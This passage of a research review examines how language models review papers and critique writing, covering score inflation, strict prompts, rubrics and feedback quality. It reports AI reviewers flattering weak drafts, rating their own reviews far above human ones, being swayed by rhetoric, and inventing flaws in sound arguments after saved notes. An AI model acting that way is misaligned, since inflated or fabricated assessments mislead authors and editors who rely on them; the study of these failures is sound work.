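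Żurawicki and colleagues report much higher coverage, 93% for GPT-5, but they used a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to decide whether two comments made the same point. Lenient matching can raise coverage considerably. Liang and colleagues discarded GPT-4's weaker matches because people often disagreed with those matches.

GPT-5's coverage also comes from making more comments. Fichtl and colleagues counted a median of 36 concerns in its reviews and 11 in the human ones. When they compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 covered about as much as a human reviewer. The longer list may still help an author improve a draft before submission, but many of the extra concerns did not appear in the human reviews, and nobody checked whether they were valid.

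Fichtl and colleagues used an automated measure of specificity and found that GPT-5's comments were also more detailed than human reviewers' comments, while Llama's and Qwen's were slightly more general. GPT-5 suggested a fix for every weakness it raised, whereas human reviewers did so for 69% of theirs. But models more often asked for new experiments, while people more often asked for clearer explanations, which usually take less work.

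Models can also review papers faster than people. One scientist in Liang and colleagues' survey received a reasonably good review in five minutes, while conference reviews can take weeks or months. Li, Gu and colleagues checked whether model reviews lead to better papers. A model had revised 22 model-written papers in response to its reviews, and people judged that it had improved the papers on 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could address.

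How good the reviews seem depends on who judges them. When Fichtl and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, it gave its own ICLR reviews an average of 6.7 out of 7 and the human reviews 3.5. In *PeerCheck* (2026), which tested older models, people rated 67% of human reviews as high quality, compared with 32% of model reviews written from a standard prompt and 60% from a revised one. GPT-5 may write better reviews than the older models, but its ratings of its own reviews are poor evidence of that.

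The scores are the weakest part of these reviews. GPT-5 found nearly half of the essential weaknesses in the papers in Fichtl and colleagues' study but gave them too little weight in its verdict. Its average score for the rejected papers was 6.41, which is on the accepting side of the ICLR scale. Fichtl and colleagues recommend that human reviewers form their own judgment before reading a model's comments, and then treat those comments as possible faults to check.

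## Ten sets of instructions for scoring the same 7,083 papers

An editor who finds a model's scores too generous could rewrite the instructions before giving up on the model. Qin and colleagues tested how much this helps. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 review 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 under ten different prompts, then compared its scores with the average of each paper's three to five human ratings. Only the prompts changed, so they account for the differences between the results, apart from some variation between runs.

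### From a review form to an order to mark down

All ten prompts asked for written comments, scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall rating from 1 to 10. Five of them formed a series that became more demanding:

1. Review form. The researchers told DeepSeek that it was an ICLR reviewer, gave it the paper and a form, and asked for specific strengths and weaknesses and a reason for each score.
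2. Reviewer guidelines. They added things to check, such as proofs, comparisons with strong existing methods and unrealistic test settings. An interesting idea without solid support was not to get a high rating.
3. Conduct rules. They told the model to be objective, not to guess who the authors were, and to count unresolved doubts and neglected ethical risks against the paper.
4. Selectivity. They changed the model's role to area chair and asked for a conservative review. A rating of 6 now required clear novelty, sound methods and strong evaluation, and a rating of 7 required comprehensive evidence. If the model hesitated between two adjacent scores, it had to choose the lower one.
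5. Marking down. They told the model that average ratings at large conferences are around 5.0 to 5.5. It had to form a preliminary rating and then usually lower it by about one point, or by up to two if the paper had noticeable weaknesses. Only papers that were strong in every respect could escape the deduction.

The other five prompts varied the tone and depth of the review. The "standard" prompt asked for a balanced assessment, the "constructive" one for respectful advice on improvements, and the "critical" one for a sceptical search for weak assumptions, missing evidence and exaggerated claims. The "domain expert" prompt asked for technical depth, and the "quick" one for only the decisive points. These five also changed the order of the review form, putting the three component scores before the strengths and weaknesses. The researchers also told the model not to let the style of the review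 affect its scores.

| Prompt | Score inflation | Standard deviation of the errors | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review form | 1.460 | 1.157 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| Reviewer guidelines | 1.397 | 1.160 | 1.526 | 0.392 |
| Conduct rules | 1.399 | 1.148 | 1.528 | 0.399 |
| Selectivity | 0.199 | 1.153 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| Marking down | 0.052 | 1.183 | 0.961 | 0.321 |
| Standard | 1.330 | 1.127 | 1.464 | 0.423 |
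| Constructive | 1.295 | 1.148 | 1.449 | 0.389 |
| Critical | 0.748 | 1.146 | 1.115 | 0.403 |
| Domain expert | 1.362 | 1.134 | 1.495 | 0.415 |
| Quick | 1.359 | 1.136 | 1.490 | 0.407 |

The reviewer guidelines are closest to what most people mean by criteria, and they had little effect. Inflation fell from 1.460 to 1.397, and the rank correlation rose from 0.377 to 0.392. The selectivity instructions cut inflation to 0.199, but the rank correlation was 0.387. DeepSeek scored 87% of the papers above their human average with the review form and 53% with the selectivity instructions, but the selectivity instructions made it hardly any better at telling which papers the reviewers had preferred.

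None of the prompts made much difference to the ranking. If the scores followed a bell curve without ties, DeepSeek would have put about 61% of pairs of papers in the right order at the lowest correlation in the table, and about 64% at the highest. Guessing would give 50%.

### Strictness as subtraction

The standard deviation in the table measures how much the model's error varies from paper to paper. If a model scored every paper exactly 1.5 points too high, its inflation would be 1.5 and the standard deviation of its errors would be 0. The two figures together determine the average of the squared errors:

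$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{inflation}^2 + \text{standard deviation}^2$$

For the review form, this gives 1.460² + 1.157², or 2.132 + 1.339 = 3.470. For selectivity, it gives 0.199² + 1.153², or 0.040 + 1.329 = 1.369. The error fell by 2.101, and lower inflation accounts for 2.092 of that, or more than 99%. The part of the error that varies between papers barely changed.

An editor could have kept the same prompt and got nearly the same result by subtracting 1.261 points from every score DeepSeek gave with the review form.

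| Scores | Inflation | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review form | 1.460 | 1.157 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| Review form minus 1.261 | 0.199 | 1.157 | about 0.94 | 0.377 |
| Selectivity | 0.199 | 1.153 | 0.942 | 0.387 |

The first, second and fourth figures in the middle row follow exactly from the subtraction. The 0.94 is an estimate that assumes the errors follow a bell curve. The same assumption gives 1.574 for the original review-form scores, close to the real figure of 1.577.

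DeepSeek gives whole-number scores, so the selectivity prompt can't have lowered every paper's score by the same amount. The two prompts might also have misordered different papers and still matched the human ranking equally well. Qin and colleagues don't report how closely the two prompts' scores agreed with each other, which would settle the question for DeepSeek.

A mean absolute error of 0.942 is close to what a critic would get by giving every paper the same average rating without reading any of them. Human averages for these papers cluster in the middle of the scale, so that critic's error would be roughly 1.0. (This is an estimate from other figures in the paper.) Most of the improvement from 1.577 therefore only brought DeepSeek to about that level.

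Permission to be harsh barely changed how DeepSeek ranked the papers. If it had recognised the weak papers and held back from saying so, that permission should have let it separate them from the good ones. It seems more likely that DeepSeek scored generously, and that its scores already reflected most of what it could tell about the papers' relative quality. But the study measured only scores, not comments, so DeepSeek may have softened its wording in ways that the ratings don't show.

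### Why marking down hurt the ranking

The fifth prompt gave the closest average, only 0.052 points above the human one, and the worst rank correlation, 0.321. The close average isn't surprising, since the researchers had told DeepSeek that conferences average 5.0 to 5.5 and how to reach that average. But that information doesn't help distinguish papers that deserve a 4 from those that deserve a 7.

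The prompt let the model decide how many points to take off each paper, whereas taking exactly one point off every paper would have left their order unchanged. Suppose the model gives one paper a preliminary 7 and another a 6, then takes two points off the first for a weakness it had already counted and one point off the second. Both end up at 5. The researchers also told the model that promising but imperfect papers typically belong between 4 and 6, which may have pushed many papers of different quality onto the same few scores.

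The component scores give this explanation some support. The deduction applied only to the overall rating. From the selectivity prompt to the marking-down prompt, the rank correlation fell by 0.066 for the overall rating but only 0.022 for contribution and 0.013 for presentation, and it rose by 0.016 for soundness. If the marking-down prompt had made DeepSeek worse at judging papers in general, its ranking for soundness should have gotten worse too. The researchers didn't test the deduction separately from the other changes in that prompt, so this explanation is likely but not established.

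The marking-down prompt also had a slightly larger mean absolute error than the selectivity prompt (0.961 against 0.942), although its average was closer. Someone choosing by average alone would have picked the prompt with the worst ranking of the ten.

### What a critical tone changed

Of the ten prompts, the critical one is closest to what an author might type, such as "be harsh". Compared with the standard prompt, it cut inflation from 1.330 to 0.748 and mean absolute error from 1.464 to 1.115, but rank correlation also fell slightly, from 0.423 to 0.403. DeepSeek lowered its scores by more than half a point even though the prompt told it not to lower them mechanically, so an instruction about tone can change scores despite such a warning.

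The critical prompt worsened the ranking of papers more for soundness than for the overall rating. Its soundness scores averaged 0.076 points below the human average and had the smallest mean absolute error of the ten prompts (0.348), but their rank correlation was by far the lowest, at 0.229, compared with 0.348 for the standard prompt. DeepSeek may have found something to doubt in nearly every paper, sound or not. An author who uses a critical prompt to find out whether an argument is sound should therefore check each objection and not rely on the lower score.

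Asking DeepSeek for constructive feedback didn't make its scores more generous. Inflation was 1.295 with the constructive prompt, slightly lower than with the standard one.

The standard prompt's lead over the basic review form (0.423 against 0.377) is larger than any gain from the reviewer guidelines. Both prompts named the same dimensions and used the same scales. The difference might come from the request for balance or the order of the form, but several things changed at once. The result suggests that small choices in a prompt's layout can matter as much as adding another page of standards.

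### Weak papers, strong papers and long titles

Qin and colleagues then used the standard prompt to compare DeepSeek with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sorted the papers into three groups by average human rating, rounded to a whole number.

| Human rating | Papers | Inflation across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 4) | 2,126 | about 2.40 to 3.22 |
| Middle (5 to 6) | 3,764 | 1.19 to 1.73 |
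| High (7 to 10) | 1,193 | above or below zero, depending on the model |

Subtracting the same amount from every score can't correct this pattern. Taking off 1.3 points would bring the middle group close to the human average, but weak papers would still score 1.1 to 1.9 points too high, and the best papers would lose points even though some models hadn't overrated them.

As with the undergraduate assignments, part of the pattern is a statistical effect, since some papers were in the low group only because they had unusually harsh reviewers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean avoided this by leaving out the review they used to sort the papers, and GPT-4o's own reviews still gave higher scores than the human ones in every group. GPT-4o's scores for soundness, presentation and contribution hardly rose with the paper's quality. So models can score weak papers too generously, though the gaps in the table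 probably overstate how much.

The errors also varied by subject. Even after the researchers adjusted each model's scores to have the same average and spread as the human ones, all four models scored papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points too low, although they ranked those papers relatively well. They scored papers on the social and ethical effects of AI too high and ranked them less well.

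Title length was strongly associated with the models' errors. The researchers compared the third of papers with the longest titles with the third with the shortest, adjusting for subject, the authors' characteristics and a prediction of each paper's human rating. Relative to the human reviewers, the models favoured papers with long titles by 0.74 to 0.91 points. They were less generous to papers with many formulas, by 0.10 to 0.29 points. Lengthening a title might not raise a paper's score, because papers with long titles may differ in ways the researchers didn't adjust for. The human reviewers, rather than the models, might also be biased. Still, two papers with the same human rating can get predictably different scores from a model, and a general instruction to be strict isn't designed to correct that.

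### Whether human disagreement explains the weak ranking

A low correlation with human ratings might be weak evidence about the model, because human reviewers often disagree with each other. Two reviewers' overall ratings of the same paper differed by 1.397 points on average. With the review form, DeepSeek's differed from an individual reviewer's by 1.831 points, or 31% more. For presentation, it disagreed with the reviewers no more than they did with each other. The researchers report this comparison only for the review form. Much of the gap in the overall rating probably comes from DeepSeek's inflated scores, so it would likely be smaller under the selectivity prompt.

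These disagreements can affect which papers are accepted. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 as if the conference had accepted the papers with the highest average ratings. In that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved a rating by one level, which was two points on that year's scale.

Still, noise in the human ratings can't explain why DeepSeek's correlation with them was only about 0.4. Qin and colleagues estimated that the reliability of the average human rating ranged from about 0.60 to 0.73 across the large research areas. The highest correlation a critic could expect is the square root of the reliability, so even someone who knew exactly what a huge panel of reviewers would think would correlate at only about 0.78 to 0.85 with these small panels.

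The researchers also showed that the papers' text contains more information about the ratings than DeepSeek used. They used the human ratings of some papers to train a predictor built on SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, and tested it on the others. Its rank correlation was 0.607 and its mean absolute error 0.790, both better than DeepSeek achieved with any of the ten prompts. The predictor had thousands of rated examples from the same conference, so it could learn which topics and styles reviewers liked that year without being able to judge an argument. It is a useful benchmark for predicting ratings, but it doesn't write criticism an author could use.

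### What the ten prompts leave open

Even the barest prompt included a review form, three named dimensions and a scale with labels such as "borderline reject". The study therefore compares prompts that have some criteria with prompts that have more. It can't show the effect of adding criteria to a prompt that has none, such as "What do you think of this?", and that effect might be the largest. The reviewer guidelines may also have changed little because DeepSeek already applied similar standards when told to act as an ICLR reviewer.

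The researchers changed several instructions at once in the last two prompts of the series. The selectivity prompt included a new role, conditions for high ratings and a rule to choose the lower of two scores. That rule can't explain the whole effect, because it could lower a paper's score by at most one point and the average fell by 1.2 points from the previous version. The conditions for ratings of 6 and 7 are partly criteria, because they describe what earns each score, so the prompt did more than ask for strictness. But these conditions didn't improve the ranking, which weakens the case that DeepSeek only needed to know what a 6 or a 7 meant.

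DeepSeek may have seen some of these papers and reviews in training, so the true correlations could be lower than those in the table. Memory is less likely to explain the differences between prompts, since every prompt was used on the same papers. The researchers chose the standard prompt for the four-model comparison because it had produced DeepSeek's best ranking on these papers, so its lead might shrink on new ones.

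The difference between 0.377 and 0.387 is so small that it could be due to chance, even with 7,083 papers. The ranking may not have improved at all, which strengthens the comparison with subtraction.

### Strict prompts with other models

No published study appears to have repeated all ten prompts with another model, but two have tested strict instructions. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini score 991 papers from ICLR 2023, which allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. In one condition, they told the model to be critical and showed it an example paper for each score, chosen because all its human reviewers had given it that score. In another, they gave it no examples. In the third, they told it to act as the most critical reviewer on a top committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed.

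| Instructions | Papers scored 3 | Papers scored 5 | Papers scored 6 | Papers scored 8 | Average, from these shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With example papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 |
| Without examples | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 |
| Most critical reviewer | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 |

Without examples, the model gave two-thirds of the papers an 8. The harsh instruction made it stricter, but it still gave most papers the same score, a 6, which was the next score down. Two randomly chosen papers had about a 53% chance of getting identical scores without examples and 56% with the harsh instruction, but only 38% with the example papers. Examples may help a model make finer distinctions, although Zhu and colleagues don't report whether those distinctions matched the human ranking better.

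The closest replication is *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested five models on 120 papers from ICLR 2026, using a standard prompt and a strict one that required concrete evidence for high ratings. The figures below are averages over many reworded versions of each paper, and the last column compares each model's ranking under the two prompts.

| Model | Standard prompt | Strict prompt | Change | Rank correlation between prompts |
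|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.70 | 6.52 | -1.18 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.98 | 4.75 | -2.23 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.37 | 4.43 | -1.94 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.45 | 4.76 | -0.69 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.97 | 4.21 | -0.76 | 0.94 |

This is the comparison missing for DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 kept the papers in almost the same order when they became stricter, much as if they had subtracted a constant from every score. The other three models reordered the papers more. Li, Wang and colleagues compared the two prompts only with each other, so the table doesn't show whether the reordering brought a model closer to the human reviewers or further away.

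Two of these models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, also had little or no inflation to remove. The researchers chose equal numbers of papers from six ranges of human ratings, so the human average for the whole set must lie between about 4.3 and 5.6. Both models' average scores were already within that range under the standard prompt. Telling such models to be strict may only replace scores that were about right with scores that are too low.

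Results from Żurawicki and colleagues seem to contradict this stability, since four of their five models gave scores under one set of instructions that showed almost no agreement with their scores under another. But the study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which falls when one prompt produces generally lower scores, even if the ranking stays the same. The low agreement could reflect an overall rise or fall in scores, a different ranking or both.

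Changing the model can affect the ranking far more than changing the prompt. Across the ten prompts, DeepSeek's rank correlation ranged from 0.321 to 0.423. When Fichtl and colleagues gave three models the same conference guidelines, the correlations ranged from about zero to 0.60, for only 50 papers. GPT-5's correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they used the median human score instead of the mean, but the other two models stayed near zero.

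Strict instructions also did not make models ignore presentation. In their strict prompt, Li, Wang and colleagues told the models not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. They then compared versions of each paper that gave more or less emphasis to the same reported results. The version with more emphasis scored 0.46 points higher on average under the standard prompt and 0.72 points higher under the strict one. Across all six kinds of rewording, the strict prompt did not consistently change how sensitive the models were to the wording. In preliminary tests, *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that models scored papers differently when only the writing style had changed. Varying the review prompt did not alter the direction or statistical significance of any of these effects.

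## Written comments with and without supplied criteria

An author revising a draft needs comments more than a score. Strict prompts lowered DeepSeek's scores without improving its ranking, but that is little evidence of whether criteria improve a model's comments. Suppose the student asks for feedback on the claim, the evidence and the best objection in her bus essay. The criteria might lead the model to point out the bad inference about traffic. They might also lead it to make a weak complaint about her claim, which is already clear, because the claim is one of the criteria. And if she has misquoted the mayor, the model might leave that out because it falls outside the three criteria, although it would have mentioned it in reply to "What do you think of this?"

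### Criteria taken from style guides

Yuan, Liu and Gallé (2024), in *LLMCrit*, tested supplied criteria on models that are long out of date. They collected guidelines for three kinds of writing: introductions to research papers, Python code, and posts on a Reddit forum for story ideas. Claude 2 turned the guidelines into short criteria, and two researchers removed duplicates, leaving 83. One criterion for introductions was whether the text identifies its subject and gives enough background. The researchers grouped related criteria into aspects, with 14 aspects covering the 47 criteria for code.

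They then took 100 texts of each kind, used a model to alter half of the texts to break some of the criteria, and asked seven models for feedback on all of them. Each model worked under four conditions: with no help, with the criteria, with worked examples (other texts with feedback on them), and with both.

To judge the feedback, the researchers applied four tests in order and dropped any comment that failed one:

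1. Validity: it is feedback on a text, not general writing advice or the criterion repeated.
2. Contextualization: it concerns the author's text, not one of the worked examples.
3. Constructiveness: it criticises something or suggests a change under a given criterion. Praise alone fails.
4. Helpfulness: the author could act on it, and it contains no factual errors.

Claude 2 judged the comments, with the task split up because it judged helpfulness poorly in a single step. On comments where two human annotators agreed, Claude 2 matched them on helpfulness 88.5% of the time. But the annotators called 82% of comments helpful, so a judge that always answered "helpful" would have done nearly as well, and small differences in measured helpfulness mean little.

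Supplying criteria had its largest effect on constructiveness, the share of criteria on which the feedback offered criticism or a suggestion. That share rose by 25.8 percentage points on average, compared with 10.1 for worked examples.

| Model | Helpful, no criteria | Helpful, with criteria | Unhelpful, no criteria | Unhelpful, with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 589 | 1,267 | 103 | 170 |
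| Command 52B | 265 | 909 | 90 | 361 |
| LongAlpaca 13B | 165 | 557 | 87 | 446 |
| Together 7B | 152 | 200 | 57 | 95 |

With criteria, all four models produced more comments, both helpful and unhelpful. The share of helpful comments rose from 85% to 88% for GPT-4 but fell from 65% to 56% for LongAlpaca. GPT-4's comments became more helpful with criteria in all three kinds of writing, while most other models' comments became slightly less helpful.

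When given worked examples, some weaker models started to comment on the example instead of the author's text. For paper introductions, where the examples were long, the share of Together's feedback that concerned the right text fell from 80% to 38%, while GPT-4's fell only from 100% to 94%. Examples also made the models less critical than criteria did, perhaps because the sample feedback included praise. On the Reddit posts, GPT-4 made 1,267 helpful comments with criteria alone, 904 with examples alone, and 873 with both. Yuan and colleagues therefore consider criteria alone a reasonable choice in practice.

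GPT-4 criticised even more when it was given the Reddit criteria one at a time rather than in groups of about four. It commented on 69.5% of the criteria, up from 57.5%, but the share of those comments that were helpful fell from 88.2% to 83.8%.

The design exaggerates the benefit of criteria. Each model wrote a separate reply for every aspect when given criteria, six for a Reddit post and fourteen for a piece of code, but only one reply without them. Some of the extra comments may have appeared only because the model was asked more often. The researchers also counted only comments that fell under a listed criterion, so a model working without criteria got no credit for spotting other faults.

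The 57.5% figure is a little suspicious because half of the posts were unaltered and came from the 1,000 most popular on the forum, yet GPT-4 had a criticism or suggestion under more than half of the criteria. A comment could count as helpful for being specific and usable, even if the post had no fault worth fixing.

Rashkin and colleagues provide better evidence that criteria direct attention to missed faults. They planted faults in short stories, and feedback matched those faults more closely when the request named six kinds of fault. Criteria may help less with faults that a model rarely notices. For code, Yuan and colleagues found that criteria increased criticism most for the rules a model already tended to comment on.

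### An expert prompt for paper reviews

Criteria can also change how a model argues. Yang, Thelwall and He studied this in *Beyond Human-Likeness* with papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reviewed 11,560 papers using ordinary reviewer instructions. It then reviewed 600 of them, 200 each from the accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers, using an "expert" prompt. This prompt kept the same review form but stressed concerns such as the importance of the problem, robustness, alternative explanations, and the fit between claims, methods and evidence.

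The researchers split every review into single weaknesses and single questions and coded each one by its function. A weakness counted as high-order if it concerned the paper's ideas, contribution or awareness of its own limits, rather than a missing detail or a procedure. They also scored how fully the reviewer had argued each weakness, from 1 for a bare claim to 5 for a criticism that dealt with a counterargument. In a review of the bus essay, "The traffic claim is unsupported" would score 1. It would score 3 if the reviewer added that the new riders may have walked before, so the ridership figure can't show a fall in driving.

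The researchers coded each question for how much explanation it required, how many parts of the paper the authors would have to connect to answer it, and whether it suggested a revision. "Could you add traffic counts from before and after fares ended?" suggests a revision. "How do the ridership figures, the size of the town and the claim about traffic fit together?" requires the student to connect more parts of the essay but doesn't suggest what to change.

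| Measure, for the 600 papers | Human reviews | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-order weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Average argument score for weaknesses | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Weaknesses both high-order and argued with reasons | 8.8% | 11.6% | 37.7% |
| Average integration score for questions | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Questions that point towards a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

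The expert prompt named high-order concerns, which shifted Gemma's comments slightly towards them and closed about two-fifths of the gap with human comments in high-order weaknesses. It also brought the depth of Gemma's questions slightly closer to the human level. Otherwise, it mostly strengthened tendencies Gemma already had. Without it, Gemma argued the weaknesses it identified somewhat more fully than humans did, and the expert prompt made that gap more than seven times as large. The prompt also led Gemma to write questions that connected more parts of each paper but pointed towards a revision less often.

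Comments that are less like those of human reviewers aren't necessarily worse. Many of the weaknesses the human reviewers listed were claims without reasons, and an author can check a criticism more easily when it comes with reasons. But a model can argue at length for a trivial objection, and the study coded what the comments did without checking whether they were right. An author who reads a page of fully argued objections may therefore trust the review more without having better grounds to.

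Gemma also coded the reviews, and the largest change depends on its least reliable label, whether a weakness included reasoning. When people checked 150 weaknesses, their chance-corrected agreement with Gemma on this label was only 0.31, compared with 0.73 for Qwen3 32B. Most of the differences between human and ordinary model reviews kept the same direction when the researchers used Qwen to write the reviews, code them or both. The size of the jump from 1.77 to 2.96 is less certain.

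### Asking for harshness

Many writers ask for a harsher critique without supplying criteria. One blogger tried this with GPT-5 on half-finished essay notes that opened well but then broke into unconnected paragraphs. When asked for its opinion, GPT-5 called the notes compelling and thought-provoking and suggested smoother transitions. When asked for a harsh critique, it wrote that they read like unfinished notes and that their structure hid weak reasoning.

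The harsh reply was closer to the author's own view, but the two critiques contradicted each other. The ordinary one praised the tone's balance of irony and sincerity and the writer's vulnerability, while the harsh one called the irony lazy and saw more posturing than introspection. The blogger then repeated the test with a finished post and disagreed with most of the harsh critique, which objected to a deliberate repetition and again contradicted the ordinary critique in places.

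This is an anecdote about two texts, and their author was the only judge. But it shows the problem a writer faces, since nothing in either reply shows which one to believe.

In a controlled experiment, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that demanding rigour can make models invent faults. *The Memory Trap* studied assistants that keep notes about a user between conversations. In one conversation, the user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had left errors uncorrected, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. The model could save a note about this. The researchers then loaded its notes into new conversations and asked for feedback on 40 sound arguments.

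Without the notes, the five Claude models claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of the arguments. With them, the figure was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. All five models also gave lower grades to correct mathematical proofs. Sonnet 4.6, the fifth model, also judged whether each piece of feedback on the arguments asserted a flaw. Errors in its judgments are unlikely to explain so large a change.

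The researchers reported the effect of these notes only for good work, so the results don't show whether the notes helped the models find real errors. The notes recorded a wish for rigour, and most stated a general rule for judging the user's work rather than a list of things to check. Still, an author whose assistant has saved such a preference could get invented objections without asking for a harsh critique.

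### A comment for every heading

A list of headings might create similar pressure if a model tries to write something under each one. The clearest example comes from *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026), which compared models' comments on university students' writing with the instructors' own comments. The test used 3,499 paragraphs, each with at least one instructor comment.

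The researchers split all the feedback into single points and had a model rate how similar each pair of points was, from 0 to 4. They then paired the model's points with the instructors' points, one to one, so that the total similarity was as high as possible. Precision is that total divided by the highest total the model's points could have reached, so it falls when a model makes many comments that no instructor made. Recall uses the instructors' points in the same way and shows how much of their feedback the model covered. The F1 score combines precision *p* and recall *r*:

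$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

In some conditions, the researchers gave the models six categories of feedback: task constraints, concepts, elaboration, clarification, mistakes and praise. These are kinds of comment rather than standards of quality, but they work as headings. They strongly affected GPT-5.1's feedback when it had the rubric and no limit on the number of comments.

| Instructions to GPT-5.1 | Comments | Comments per paragraph | Precision | Recall |
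|---|---|---|---|---|
| No categories | 6,764 | 1.9 | 0.226 | 0.285 |
| Six categories | 17,739 | 5.1 | 0.089 | 0.294 |
| No categories, five examples | 5,560 | 1.6 | 0.299 | 0.310 |
| Six categories, five examples | 4,371 | 1.2 | 0.318 | 0.259 |

With the six categories, GPT-5.1 wrote about five comments per paragraph, as one would expect if it commented under nearly every category. The 10,975 extra comments raised recall by only 0.009. Some of them may have been correct, since an instructor doesn't mention everything. But a student would have had to read nearly three times as many comments to find roughly the same number that matched her instructor's.

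Giving the model five sample comments from instructors prevented this, and so did limiting it to one comment per paragraph. Under that limit, the categories raised GPT-5.1's F1 score from 0.296 to 0.316. The categories did harm only when the model could fill all of them and had no examples of how selective an instructor would be.

The other four models did not react this way. Their number of comments changed by between -10% and 13% when they received the categories, although one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was already writing almost five comments per paragraph without them. Naming concerns in the prompt can even coincide with a shorter list. Gemma listed about 13.5 weaknesses per paper with the ordinary reviewer instructions and 7.6 with the expert prompt, though the first figure covers all 11,560 papers and the second only the 600. Supplying criteria therefore carries a risk that some models,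 with some prompts, will fill every heading, but this is not a general result.

### Faults that no criterion names

It is much harder to tell whether criteria make a model ignore everything else, because researchers often build the criteria into the test. Yuan and colleagues gave no credit for comments outside their list. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) trained a model to judge whether feedback on school essays was valid, meaning it could be inferred from the rubric's description of the essay's score. By that definition, a correct comment on a fault the rubric leaves out would tend to look invalid. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compares prompts with and without definitions of seven feedback types, but every prompt includes the rubric, so the comparison can't show what the rubric changes.

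The instructors' comments offer an indirect check because they often went beyond the rubric. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues explain that the rubrics mainly covered whether a draft met the assignment's requirements, whereas the instructors wrote about matters such as voice, development of ideas and the reader's interest. If the rubric had made the models neglect those matters, the models' comments should have covered less of what the instructors said.

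Overall, including the assignment and its rubric in the prompt raised recall in nine of the twelve direct comparisons in the researchers' full results with prompts that left both out. This count excludes prompts with worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning. Six of the twelve comparisons had a limit of one comment per paragraph, so a comment based on the rubric would have had to displace some other comment. Recall rose in five of those six.

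These changes were small, at most 0.04. The study didn't separate faults that the rubric covered from faults that it left out, so a model could have improved on the listed faults and become worse on the others. The reviews of ICLR papers contain one hint of such a trade-off. With the expert prompt, which stressed scientific judgment, a smaller share of Gemma's questions pointed towards a revision. But this change in the kind of question doesn't show that Gemma missed any faults.

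Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A simple test would be to plant two faults in each essay, such as a bad inference that the criteria cover and a misquotation that they don't, and ask models for feedback with and without the criteria. If the criteria made models catch the inference more often but the misquotation less often, writers would know that supplying a list can leave other faults unnoticed. In the meantime, the student could submit her essay in two separate conversations, once with her three criteria and once with an open-ended prompt, and check whether the second critique mentions the mayor.

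## How detailed a grading rubric needs to be

A full rubric describes what earns each score, so it takes a teacher much longer to write than a list of three criteria. Much of that effort would be wasted if models could already roughly distinguish weak essays from good ones. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested how much the descriptions add by having four models score the same essays with no rubric, a short one and a full one.

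### No rubric, 78 words or 375 words

The 12,100 essays come from TOEFL11, a collection of exam answers by people writing in English as a second language. Expert ratings place each essay in a low, medium or high group. With no rubric, Yoshida told the models only to rate the essay from 0 to 5. The 78-word short rubric had one line for each score. A 2, for example, meant poor organisation, too few examples and frequent language errors. The full rubric was the exam's own and had 375 words.

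Yoshida counted a model's score above 3 as high, a 3 as medium and anything lower as low. He then compared these groups with the experts' groups using quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises larger disagreements more heavily.

| Model | Kappa with the short rubric, compared with none | Kappa with the full rubric, compared with the short one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Higher | Higher by less than 0.01 |
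| Llama 3 70B | Higher | Higher by less than 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | Higher | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Lower | Lower |

The extra 297 words had almost no effect for the first three models. With 12,100 essays, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The extra words also made the prompt about twice as long as it was without a rubric, while the short rubric lengthened it by about a quarter.

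Gemini's scores rose as the rubric became more detailed, moving further from the experts' scores. Kappa can fall when a model's scores rise even if its ranking of the essays stays the same, so the lower kappa doesn't show that Gemini got worse at telling good essays from weak ones. Yoshida doesn't report the rank correlations that would show whether it did.

The same doubt applies to the gains in the other models. Without a rubric, the prompt doesn't define whether a 3 means a middling essay or a poor one, and a one-line description does. The short rubric may therefore have helped the models use the scale as the experts did without improving their judgment of the essays. The condition without a rubric may also have been slightly confusing, because Yoshida's template tells the model to base its rating on "the rubric below", and he may have left that phrase in.

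Agreement was around 0.6, whereas Yoshida cites a typical kappa of 0.8 to 0.9 between experts. He concludes that a short rubric is usually enough, but that none of these models should score essays on its own. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

Yoshida, in *Are the Reasoning Models Good at Automated Essay Scoring?*, tested o3-mini and o4-mini, newer models that work through a problem before they answer, on essays from the same collection. These models agreed with the experts significantly less than GPT-4o mini did. Their scores also varied more when given the same request again, with a reliability of about 0.7 compared with 0.95 for GPT-4o mini.

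### Later models and other essays

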